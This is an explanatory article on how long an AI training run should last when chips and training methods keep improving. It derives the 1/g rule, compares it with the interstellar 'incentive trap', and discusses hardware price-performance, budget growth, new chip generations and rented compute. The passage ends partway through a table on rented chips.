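# The optimal duration of an AI training run when hardware and algorithms keep improving

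## Why a long training run can be overtaken by a later one

The optimal duration of an AI training run is the length that yields the most capable model by a given date while chips and training methods keep improving. A developer who waits six months to start has better chips and methods than one who starts today, but six months less to use them. If a run exceeds a certain length, another developer can start later, train for less time and finish on the same day with a better model. Estimates of that length range from 3.6 years, in the simplest case of *The longest training run* (2022), by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, to a few months, based on the rates of progress that researchers estimated in 2026.

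### Training runs and effective compute

A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The weights start out random. Thousands of chips process the training data in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each one to bring the model's predictions closer to the data. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own scored attempts at a task instead of a fixed set of data. The duration of a run is the wall-clock time from start to finish, regardless of how many chips are used.

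The unit of that work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation that training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token of text. A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

How long this takes depends on how much the developer spends on hardware and on the hardware's price-performance, the computing speed each dollar buys. Sevilla and colleagues put price-performance in 2022 at about 63 billion FLOP per second per dollar. Ten million dollars of chips would then finish the example run in 110 days if they ran at full speed throughout, which they never do in practice. After price-performance doubles, the same spending would finish the run in 55 days.

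Training methods improve as well. Ho and colleagues count one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the name is a little misleading because it also covers better training data, which may account for most of the gain. The essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute.

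Effective compute is the FLOP in a run multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If methods are three times as efficient as in a reference year, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount a developer using the reference year's methods would have needed to match it. A single multiplier is a simplification, since some innovations help large runs more than small ones. But it puts improvements in chips and methods on one scale, and the calculation depends on being able to trade one against the other.

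### Turning trends into growth rates

Published trends come as yearly multipliers, doubling times, or total factors over several years, which are hard to compare until they are converted to the same form. A convenient form is the continuous growth rate g, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiplier. Progress of 3x a year gives g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, which here is about 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

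Dividing ln 2 by a halving time in years gives the growth rate g. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to about 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Eight months is two thirds of a year, so g = 0.693 / 0.667 = 1.04, or a multiplier of 2.8x a year. For a total gain over several years, g is the natural logarithm of the gain divided by the number of years. Sevilla and colleagues based their 2022 estimate on a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition training over seven years, which gives g = ln 44 / 7 = 0.54.

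| Yearly multiplier | Growth rate g | Doubling time | 1/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35x | 0.30 | 28 months | 40 months |
| 2x | 0.69 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3x | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 10.9 months |
| 10x | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 5.2 months |

A g of 1.10 means that a quantity grows 3x a year, which is growth of 200%, not 110%; g is lower because it compounds continuously instead of once at the year's end. The last column, 1/g, is the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, and the decision to wait depends on it.

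The main reason to prefer g is that growth rates from different sources can be added. If price-performance rises 1.35x a year and methods improve 3x, effective compute per dollar rises 1.35 × 3 = 4.05x, and its growth rate is 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40. Subscripts show the source of growth: g_H for hardware, g_S for algorithms (software) and g_I for the budgets developers invest.

### The wait calculation

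The best-known version of the problem concerns starships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described an "incentive trap". Travellers who expect ships to keep getting faster have a reason to stay at home, because anyone who leaves now may find the destination already settled by people who left later. Kennedy argued that, for a given rate of growth, one departure date is better than all the others, so travellers should not wait forever.

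Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light years away. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, discusses the paper using a starting speed of 150 kilometres a second, at which the trip takes 12,000 years. The table shows what happens to travellers who leave later, assuming that the available speed doubles every century.

| Years of waiting | Length of voyage (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
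|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 500 | 375 | 875 |
| 638 | 144 | 782 |
| 690 | 100 | 790 |
| 800 | 47 | 847 |

Travellers who leave after 300 years arrive more than a thousand years later than those who leave after 638. Waiting 800 years also means a later arrival, because the much faster ship saves less travel time than the extra wait adds. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Kennedy gives nearly the same figures, a departure in about 635 years and a voyage of 145 years. That passage assumes growth of 1.4% a year, which doubles a quantity in 50 years, not 100. The two figures are probably consistent because a ship's energy rises with the square of its speed, so energy growing at 1.4% a year would double the speed about once a century.

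If speed grows at rate g, a short delay shortens the voyage by g times its current length per year of delay. While the voyage is longer than 1/g, a year of waiting saves more than a year of travel, so the ship arrives sooner by waiting. Once the voyage is down to 1/g, further waiting makes it arrive later. If speed doubles every century, the best voyage therefore lasts 144 years for any star, as long as speeds stay well below that of light. A more distant star requires a longer wait before departure.

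Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculated this threshold. Heller found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years from the first steam locomotives to the Voyager 1 probe. If that continued, it would be worth leaving at once for any destination already within 21.6 years' travel, because no later ship could get there sooner.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* made the same argument about computers seven years before Kennedy. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, presents it as a contest between two research groups, where one buys the fastest machine available and starts at once while the other waits for a faster one. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 1/g is 2.17 years, and the practical advice is not to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several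 years.

Sevilla and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI, with effective compute in place of distance and the training run in place of the voyage. Kennedy fixed the destination and looked for the earliest arrival, whereas they fixed the finishing date and looked for the most compute. In the simplest case, the best length is again 1/g. Replying to readers on Centauri Dreams, Kennedy stressed that the calculation matters most in a race between groups, where leaving at the wrong time means coming last. Sevilla and colleagues likewise picture many laboratories starting runs at different times. In any given quarter, the largest model will tend to come from whichever laboratory started closest to the best moment, even if none of them calculated when that was.

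### Refitting a run under way

A training run can move to newer hardware partway through because its entire state is a set of numbers. Engineers can stop the run, save the model's weights and the running averages the optimizer uses to adjust them, and resume on different machines. Adding or replacing chips this way is called hardware swapping. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that developers could, with engineering effort, add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

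Better methods are harder to adopt partway through a run. Weights work only in the network they were trained for, so a new architecture may make the old weights unusable, and better data cannot improve the training steps already taken. Sevilla and colleagues therefore treat the training recipe as largely fixed at the start. Improvements that a run can use only if they exist when it begins are called locked-in progress. The larger their share of all progress, the more the run resembles Kennedy's ship, which a faster ship launched later can overtake.

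*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019 to play the team video game Dota 2, mostly by having it play against itself. During the ten months of training, the game's publisher changed the rules, and the researchers kept changing the network and the information it received. Instead of starting again after each change, they refitted the system through what they called surgery. They transferred the old weights into a new network, arranged so that it played as well as the old one, and continued training. They did this more than twenty times, and roughly estimated that restarting after every major change would have taken 40 months.

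OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. The team then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the code and settings. Rerun's training took two months and used about a fifth of the compute (1.3 × 10²² FLOP against 6.7 × 10²²), and it won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Surgery, which refitted the trained system after each change, had kept the long run going, but OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached.

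Rerun is a very direct example of a later run overtaking an earlier one, but it overstates the advantage of starting later. Some of the fivefold saving came from skipping failed experiments and obsolete versions of the game. Nobody could have trained Rerun first, because its code and settings were developed over the ten months before it.

The analogy is also limited because Kennedy's travellers can wait at home while ships improve. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that progress depends on people not waiting. In 1982 the reader had run a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and a cheap home computer could later have done it in under two hours. But if every buyer had waited for the cheap computer, the sales that paid for its development would have collapsed. AI developers similarly learn much of what makes the next run better from the current one. The wait calculation is sound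 advice for a single developer whose rivals keep working, but if the whole field waited, the growth rate used in the calculation would fall.

### What the estimate is for

Forecasters want to know the optimal duration because developers have increased training compute partly by making runs longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once runs reach the optimal duration, this source of growth ends, and developers must either add chips faster or accept slower growth.

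A shorter run gives overseers less time to examine a model while it is being trained. An inspector who visits a data centre every six months could miss a four-month run entirely, and a company's own safety researchers have fewer weeks to notice a problem and stop the run.

The estimate is also used in models of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better software produces systems that improve it faster still, on a fixed stock of hardware. A new system has to finish training before it can contribute to research, so training time limits how quickly this cycle can repeat. The optimal run also gets shorter as methods improve faster, because a later run then overtakes an earlier one sooner.

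## Calculating the best length for a fixed deadline

The best length is 1/g whether the wait calculation starts from a job of fixed size or from a fixed deadline.

### A job of fixed size

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, which Chris Gottbrath and four colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote in 1999, solves the problem for a fixed job. They assumed a fixed budget and computing power per dollar that doubles every 18 months. Let N be the number of months the job would take on a machine bought today. A researcher who waits s months can buy a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job finishes this many months from now:

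s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and cuts the second, the computing time, by a fraction ln 2 / 18, or about 3.85%. When the computing time is 50 months, waiting a month saves nearly two months of computing and so shortens the total, but when it is 15 months, the saving is little more than half a month and the total grows. The saving equals the wait when the computing time is 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A job that would take N months on today's machines, where N is more than 26, should therefore wait 26 × ln(N/26) months, until the available machines could finish it in 26 months.

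Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on today's machine. According to the formula, the best wait is 12 months. The table shows the results of other waits, calculated from the same formula.

| Wait (months) | Computing time (months) | Finish (months from now) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| 6 | 32.7 | 38.7 |
| 12 | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| 18 | 20.6 | 38.6 |
| 24 | 16.4 | 40.4 |
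| 30 | 13.0 | 43.0 |

Waiting a year to start brings the result forward by about three months. Larger jobs gain more. For example, a 100-month job finishes soonest if it starts after 35 months, and it then takes 61 months including the wait.

For a job shorter than 26 months, the formula gives a negative wait, meaning that the best start date has already passed, so the practical advice is to start at once. Gottbrath and colleagues do not analyze this case. With equal budgets, anyone who starts the same short job later will also finish later.

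*Simulations* contains the same derivation in years instead of months, with two warnings. The formula assumes that the researcher never upgrades the machine after buying it, which Daan Frenkel, the paper's author, calls somewhat unrealistic. It also relies on Moore's law, an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

### A fixed deadline

Sevilla and colleagues fix the deadline T and let the developer choose the start date S. The price-performance of the chips on sale at the start is H(S), which grows at rate g. The run lasts T − S, so each dollar of hardware delivers this much compute by the deadline:

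H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative of their product with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]. At the maximum this is zero, so T − S = 1/g and the optimal duration is L = 1/g.

Delaying the start by a day makes the run faster by a fraction g/365 but a day shorter. If the run is longer than 1/g years, the extra speed more than makes up for the lost day.

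Sevilla and colleagues used g = 0.281 for hardware progress alone, which gives an optimal duration of 3.6 years. Including algorithmic progress makes it much shorter. Epoch AI's 2025 update put hardware progress at 1.35x a year and algorithmic progress at 3x a year, for a combined g of 1.40. The optimal duration is then 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The following table applies that rate to a developer whose deadline is two years away. One unit of effective compute is what the developer's budget would deliver in a month with today's chips and methods.

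| Start (months from now) | Length of run (months) | Effective compute by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 12 | 12 | 49 |
| 15.4 | 8.6 | 52 |
| 18 | 6 | 49 |
| 21 | 3 | 35 |
| 23 | 1 | 15 |

Starting today yields less than half as much as waiting 15 months. The deadline does not appear in the formula for L, so if the deadline were a year later, the best start would also be a year later and the run would still last 8.6 months. The budget and today's price-performance are also absent, because they multiply every option equally. But if the deadline is less than 8.6 months away, the developer should start immediately and accept a shorter run.

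The two problems share an answer because the run that delivers the most compute by a deadline also finishes that amount as early as possible. If another run could deliver the same amount sooner, it could continue until the deadline and deliver more, so the first run would not have delivered the most. In the 1999 example, a researcher with a deadline 38 months away who wanted to do as much as possible would wait 12 months, compute for 26, and complete exactly the 41.2-month job.

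### The cost of choosing the wrong length

The curve is quite flat near its peak. Suppose a run lasts x times the optimal duration and ends on the same date. It has x times as long to compute, but it starts with chips and methods that are e^(1−x) times as good, so it achieves x × e^(1−x) of the maximum. Sevilla and colleagues do not give this expression, but it follows directly from theirs. The table applies it to an optimum of 8.6 months. The last column shows how much later a run of each length would have to start and finish to match the best model available at the deadline.

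| Length relative to the optimum | Length (months) | Share of maximum effective compute | Delay needed to catch up (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2.1 | 53% | 5.5 |
| ½ | 4.3 | 82% | 1.7 |
| ¾ | 6.4 | 96% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 100% | 0 |
| 1½ | 12.9 | 91% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 41% | 7.7 |

A developer who trains for half the optimal time loses 18% of the effective compute, and could make that up by buying 21% more chips. The losses are larger when the length is off by more than a factor of two. A run three times the optimal length achieves only 41% of the optimal run's effective compute, because most of its work uses methods that are more than a year out of date by the time it ends.

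Because the peak is flat, the calculation tolerates errors in g. A developer who planned for 8.6 months when the true optimum was 14.2, the top of Epoch AI's range, would still get 90% of the maximum. If the true optimum was 6.1 months, the developer would get 94%. The flat peak also gives developers little reason to aim for exactly 1/g. Fairly modest considerations that the formula omits, such as a convenient release date or a gap in the data centre's schedule, can justify a run several months shorter.

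### Developers without a deadline

AI developers rarely have fixed deadlines. Sevilla and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that researchers are often happy to wait longer for better results. They reply by pointing to the competition described earlier, in which each quarter's largest model comes from the lab whose run was closest to the optimal length.

This works only if the competing laboratories have similar budgets and there are enough of them for one to choose a near-optimal length by chance. A laboratory that trains for half the optimal time can match a rival at the optimum by spending 21% more, and AI developers often differ in spending by much more than that. With only a handful of laboratories at the frontier, the quarter's largest model may come from the richest one, however long it trained.

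The reply also depends on the assumption, which Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, that the most compute-intensive model is the most impressive one. This was a reasonable approximation when they wrote in 2022, but it became a poor one in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks.

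The saving came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to reason and carry out tasks. In a rough illustration from Epoch AI, a model with $20 million of pre-training (the text-prediction stage) and $2 million of the new post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. GPT-4.5 had already struggled against smaller competitors. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

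In 2026, the largest training runs still didn't necessarily produce the best models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most about a fifth of Grok 4's total. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

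These cases are a serious problem for the reply if "largest" means the most FLOP, but less of a problem if it means the most effective compute. GPT-5 was trained later and with better methods, so its success against GPT-4.5 is an example of overtaking, not a counterexample. But outsiders can only infer the effective compute of a model like GPT-5 from its performance, which makes it true almost by definition that the model with the most effective compute is the best. The reply would also still need laboratories to have roughly equal methods at any given time, so that timing could decide between them.

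That is hard to check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Pretraining loss also does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

A simpler argument for the limit does not depend on competition. If a developer plans a run longer than 1/g, starting later and finishing on the same date would produce a better model at the same cost. This holds whether the finishing date came from a contract, a rival's plans or a guess. Anyone who prefers more effective compute to less, and who expects progress to continue at rate g, should reject the longer run.

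No similar argument rules out runs shorter than L. To improve a four-month run without changing its finishing date, the developer would have to start earlier, which may no longer be possible when the decision is made. For example, a developer who has just finished designing a model in June cannot start training it in February. This is the main reason to read L as an upper bound rather than a forecast. Sevilla and colleagues also present it as an upper bound. The value of L depends on which kinds of progress belong in g, since rising budgets, chip upgrades during a run and renting hardware all change the incentive to wait.

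### Unpredictable progress

The formula treats progress as smooth and known in advance. In practice, a new chip may disappoint, a budget may shrink, or someone may publish an unexpected method. Sevilla and colleagues did not model this uncertainty, but they borrowed the principle from portfolio theory that an investor who is unsure about the future should avoid tying up money in long projects. They concluded that their estimates of L were probably too high.

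Surprise improvements can shorten runs. Suppose a developer owns its chips and has 12 months until its deadline. A method that doubles efficiency has a 50% chance of appearing after four months, and otherwise won't appear at all. A run that starts today and continues to the deadline yields 12 months' worth of compute. If the method appears, though, the developer does better to abandon that run and start again, because eight months at double efficiency are worth 16 months at the original efficiency. The finished model then comes from an eight-month run, although the developer planned a 12-month one. A three-month run would have finished before the method appeared, so the developer would not have had to abandon it.

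Uncertainty can also favor an earlier start and a longer run. A developer who waits is relying on improvements that may not arrive, whereas one who starts now is sure of today's chips and methods. Starting early may therefore be safer if a weak model would be ruinous. The portfolio argument is stronger when the developer can respond to news, by holding back money or restarting, than when it has to commit to a date in advance.

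The best run can also be longer because new chips arrive in generations. If none is due before the deadline, waiting to start brings no hardware gain. If only methods improve, at 3x a year, g falls from 1.40 to 1.10 and the optimal duration rises from 8.6 months to 10.9. Sevilla and colleagues expected chip generations to shift the optimum by a few months at times without changing the main conclusion, and Epoch AI took the same view in 2025. The best run may therefore exceed the upper bound by a couple of months.

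Breakdowns are another source of uncertainty, and their effect depends on how much of a run's progress they destroy. When Meta trained the language model OPT, its engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines running for more than a day or two without a failure, according to a logbook cited by Sevilla and colleagues. If engineers can restore a saved copy after each failure, long and short runs lose roughly the same share of their compute, and the best length does not change.

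The risk of a fault that ruins the whole run makes the best length shorter, because a longer run is more likely to have one. If such faults occur at a rate of h per year, the length that gives the most compute on average falls from 1/g to 1/(g + h). With h = 0.3, which means about a one in four chance of losing a year-long run, the best length drops from 8.6 months to 7.1.

Repairs also take up staff time that the 1999 formula ignores. *Computational Asteroseismology* (2001), which describes a cluster astronomers built for their own calculations, reports the 26-month rule but also recommends buying slightly better parts, because the extra expense is small compared with the time spent replacing cheap ones. It also recommends fewer, faster processors, because they mean fewer repairs. For their next machine, the astronomers would budget time as well as money.

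### The value of early release

A developer with no fixed deadline still has to decide when to stop training. Each extra month increases the run's total compute by a smaller percentage than the month before. After five months, another month adds 20%, and after 8.6 months it adds about 12%. Chips and methods also improve by about 12% a month when g is 1.40. A developer that cared only about how its model compared with rivals improving at that rate would therefore stop at 8.6 months, because after that the rivals would improve faster than its model.

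Delay usually has other drawbacks, because a model can't earn revenue, attract customers or help its developer build the next one until it finishes training. If a developer therefore continues only while each additional month adds at least 20% to the run's compute, it stops after five months instead of 8.6. Training for the other 3.6 months would have added 72%, but rivals would have improved by 52% in that time, so the gain relative to them would have been only 13%. Even a modest commercial benefit from releasing early can outweigh that gain.

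Pressure to release soon probably influenced GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, or started a larger pre-training run lasting several months, but that either would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result in August 2025.

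## Which hardware and budget growth to count

Researchers can use published prices and specifications to measure how fast chips improve. How much of that improvement belongs in g depends on how the developer pays for its chips. A developer that can buy more chips during the run has less reason to delay starting than one that must spend its whole budget on the first day.

### Estimates of hardware progress

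Sevilla and colleagues took their 2022 rate, 0.281, from an earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Across all 470, released from 2006 to 2021, computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers had used in milestone projects, and every 2.95 years among the GPUs that offered the best value in each month. Epoch AI preferred the overall figure because the faster rate among the researchers' GPUs might reflect a switch to better chips rather than faster improvement in the chips themselves.

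Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is 1.35x a year, with a confidence interval of 1.25x to 1.47x, and its 2026 estimate is 1.49x a year. The last column of the table shows the optimal duration, 1/g_H, if only hardware were improving.

| Estimate | Yearly multiplier | g_H | 1/g_H (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, best-value GPUs | 1.26x | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 2022, all GPUs | 1.33x | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 2022, machine-learning GPUs | 1.40x | 0.33 | 3.0 |
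| 2025 update | 1.35x | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 2026 estimate | 1.49x | 0.40 | 2.5 |

The 2026 estimate is based on sales instead of product lists. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch AI added up the computing speed of the AI chips sold, covering 24 types, and divided it by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Chips that sold more therefore count for more. Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so handling twice as many numbers of half the length doesn't raise a chip's measured speed. The 2022 study counted only 32-bit operations, although much AI training had already moved to shorter numbers. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two estimates.

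A trend line through the 12 quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If only hardware improves, that interval gives an optimal duration of 2.0 to 3.3 years. The 49% rate is adjusted for inflation. A developer with a fixed cash budget should use the unadjusted rate of 45% a year, which gives 2.7 years.

Growth was very uneven around this average. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then grew roughly 2x a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 and its relatives to the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that Blackwell chips accounted for about 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Twelve quarters with a single change of generation are little data from which to estimate a growth rate. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have given an optimal duration of 17 years.

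A longer comparison somewhat supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is also an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years.

Buyers may get less computing power per dollar than the estimate implies. It uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real training runs don't reach. It also counts only the price of the chip, while a developer has to buy servers and the connections between them. Another Epoch AI series accounts for this by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight. The estimate also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside customer would pay.

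### When a new chip is due

A developer that knows when the next generation will arrive can replace the smooth growth rate with a simpler test. Suppose that chips m times as good per dollar will be available in w months, and that the deadline is D months away. A dollar spent today buys D months of computing at today's speed. The same dollar, held back for the new chips, buys the equivalent of m × (D − w) months. Waiting pays when the second amount is larger, which means when

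D > w × m / (m − 1)

If chips twice as good are due in three months, waiting for them gives more computing only when the deadline is more than six months away. With a deadline five months away, starting now gives five months of computing on current chips, and waiting gives the equivalent of four. With a deadline nine months away, starting now gives nine and waiting gives the equivalent of twelve. Splitting the budget between old and new chips doesn't help, because the same comparison applies to every dollar.

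| Gain per dollar (m) | Deadline needed if the chips are 3 months away | If 6 months away | If 12 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 15 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.5x | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 2x | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 3x | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months |

Small improvements are rarely worth waiting for. At Epoch AI's prices, the first Blackwell chip, the GB200, offered about 1.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, so waiting three months for it made sense if the deadline was more than about six months away. The next chip, the GB300, was only a third better than the GB200, so a three-month wait for it made sense only if the deadline was at least a year away.

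The relevant gain from new hardware is the gain per dollar, which can be much smaller than the headline speedup. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, went on sale in 2026. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train standard models, NVIDIA (2026) reported that 1,024 of the new GPUs trained a large language model in 4.14 minutes, against 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300s, a speedup of about 1.9x. On other tests the speedup was as low as 1.4x.

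The new systems also cost more to build. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, gives an estimate of $7.8 million for the components of one 72-GPU rack, with GPU costs up 57% and memory costs up 435%. If the price of the whole system rose by 57%, a twofold gain in speed would shrink to 1.27x per dollar, and a three-month wait would be worthwhile only if the deadline were at least 14 months away. A 1.4x gain in speed would become a loss per dollar, so waiting would never be worthwhile.

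The wait also lasts until the developer has the new chips running. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, describes Vera Rubin's first quarter on sale as a record debut, but those sales were only about a sixth of the company's revenue. Many customers were presumably still receiving Blackwell chips. A developer that receives the new chips late should use its own delivery date for w, not the launch date.

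### A budget that grows while the developer waits

Spending on training has risen much faster than chips have improved. In 2022 the compute in the largest runs was doubling every 6.3 months, a growth rate of 1.31. Sevilla and colleagues subtracted the 0.28 that came from hardware and attributed the remaining 1.03 to budgets growing 2.8x a year.

If a developer has to spend its whole budget on the first day, waiting brings both better chips and more money to buy them. The growth rates of hardware and budget therefore add, giving L = 1/(g_H + g_I). With the 2022 figures, this is 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months.

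More recent figures give a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. Together with hardware progress of 1.49x a year, this gives an optimal duration of 7.3 months. But part of the 3.5x reflects longer runs, which cost more even on the same chips. Another way to estimate the combined growth of hardware and budgets is to divide the growth in training compute, which has been 5x a year since 2020, by the growth in training time, which Epoch AI put at 1.4x a year. By this estimate, the computing speed devoted to a frontier run has grown about 3.6x a year, and the optimal duration is 9.4 months.

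In this case, the later run comes out ahead mainly because it costs more. If budgets grow at the 2022 rate, a developer that waits a year spends 2.8 times as much as one that starts today. The calculation helps predict which run will be the largest at a given date, but it doesn't show that waiting is a better use of a given sum. It applies to a start-up that expects its next funding round to be much larger than its last and can't borrow against it.

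### Adding chips during the run

A developer has no reason to wait for a larger budget if it can start with the money it has and add chips when more arrives. Suppose it has $100 million now, will receive another $100 million in six months, and has a deadline in twelve. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, chips bought in six months will deliver 1.22 times as much compute per dollar. One unit of compute is what $100 million of today's chips deliver in a month.

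| Plan | First $100 million | Second $100 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, add nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait six months, spend everything | 7.3 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Start now, add chips in six months | 12 | 7.3 | 19.3 |

If the developer can't add chips during the run, it should wait, because waiting delivers 14.6 units and starting now delivers 12. If it can add chips, it should start now. The second $100 million buys 7.3 units whether or not the run has already started, so only the first $100 million affects the decision, and it buys more if the developer spends it now.

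Sevilla and colleagues prove the same point for money that arrives continuously. Let I(t) be the total money available by time t, growing at rate g_I, and H(t) the price-performance of chips on sale at that time. A run that starts at S and ends at T delivers

H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

where the integral runs from u = S to u = T. The first term is the compute from the chips bought at the start. In the integral, I′(u) du is the money that arrives in a short interval around time u. The developer spends it at once on the chips then on sale, which work for the remaining T − u.

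To find the best start, differentiate with respect to S. The first term gives

H(S) × I(S) × [(g_H + g_I)(T − S) − 1]

This is the case from the previous heading, where both rates reward waiting. The integral also changes, because a later start removes the slice at its beginning. Money that would have bought extra chips during the run now counts as part of the opening purchase. The slice is H(S) × I′(S) × (T − S), and since I′(S) = g_I × I(S), the integral contributes

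− H(S) × I(S) × g_I × (T − S)

The two terms containing g_I cancel, leaving H(S) × I(S) × [g_H(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g_H. So the optimal duration is again 3.6 years at the 2022 hardware growth rate, or 2.5 years at the 2026 rate, however fast the budget grows.

Despite the name, hardware swapping in this calculation means adding new chips while the old ones keep working until the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer with a fixed budget would gain nothing from being able to change hardware partway through, because it should spend all its money at the one moment when that buys the most compute before the deadline.

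Budget growth cancels out only if new chips can join the same run promptly and work as well as the old ones. Epoch AI judged that developers could do this, so it dropped the budget term from its 2025 update. It kept the hardware term because a developer that buys chips at any point still gives up the chance to buy better ones later. Budget growth matters somewhat again once the calculation includes improvements in methods that are fixed when the run starts, because a later start then applies better methods to all the hardware, including chips added later.

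### A cluster the developer already owns

A developer that has already bought its cluster can't get next year's chips by delaying a run. If the cluster stays the same size, it delivers the same number of FLOP every day, so a month's delay loses a month of computing. Hardware improvement should then be left out of the calculation of the optimal duration. If methods were not improving either, the developer should start at once and train until the deadline.

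Better methods are then the only reason to wait, so L = 1/g_S. This is 10.9 months if methods improve 3x a year, and 22 months at the slower rate that Sevilla and colleagues used in 2022. A rival that buys newer chips later can still overtake the owner, but leaving the owner's chips unused wouldn't prevent this.

In practice, owners have other uses for their chips while they wait. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that the company would use its Fairwater data centres for large training runs and then for generating data and serving users. If the other work is as valuable as training, the owner loses very little by postponing a run and is in much the same position as a developer that rents.

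### Rented chips and resale

A chip costs the same to buy whether the run lasts a month or a year, so a longer run gets more computing out of the purchase. A renter, however, pays by the hour. Training for twice as long on half as many chips uses the same number of chip-hours, so a longer run provides no extra computing for the money, and if rents are falling, the earlier hours cost more. The renter's best plan is to rent a very large number of chips just before the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues recognized this incentive and expected their model not to apply to a renter that needs only a small fraction of the available capacity.

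The table applies this to a developer with $100 million to spend on H100s. It assumes that rents fall as fast as price-performance has been rising (49% a year) and reach $2 per chip-hour at the deadline.

| Length of run | Chips needed | Compute relative to the shortest conceivable run |
|---|---|---|
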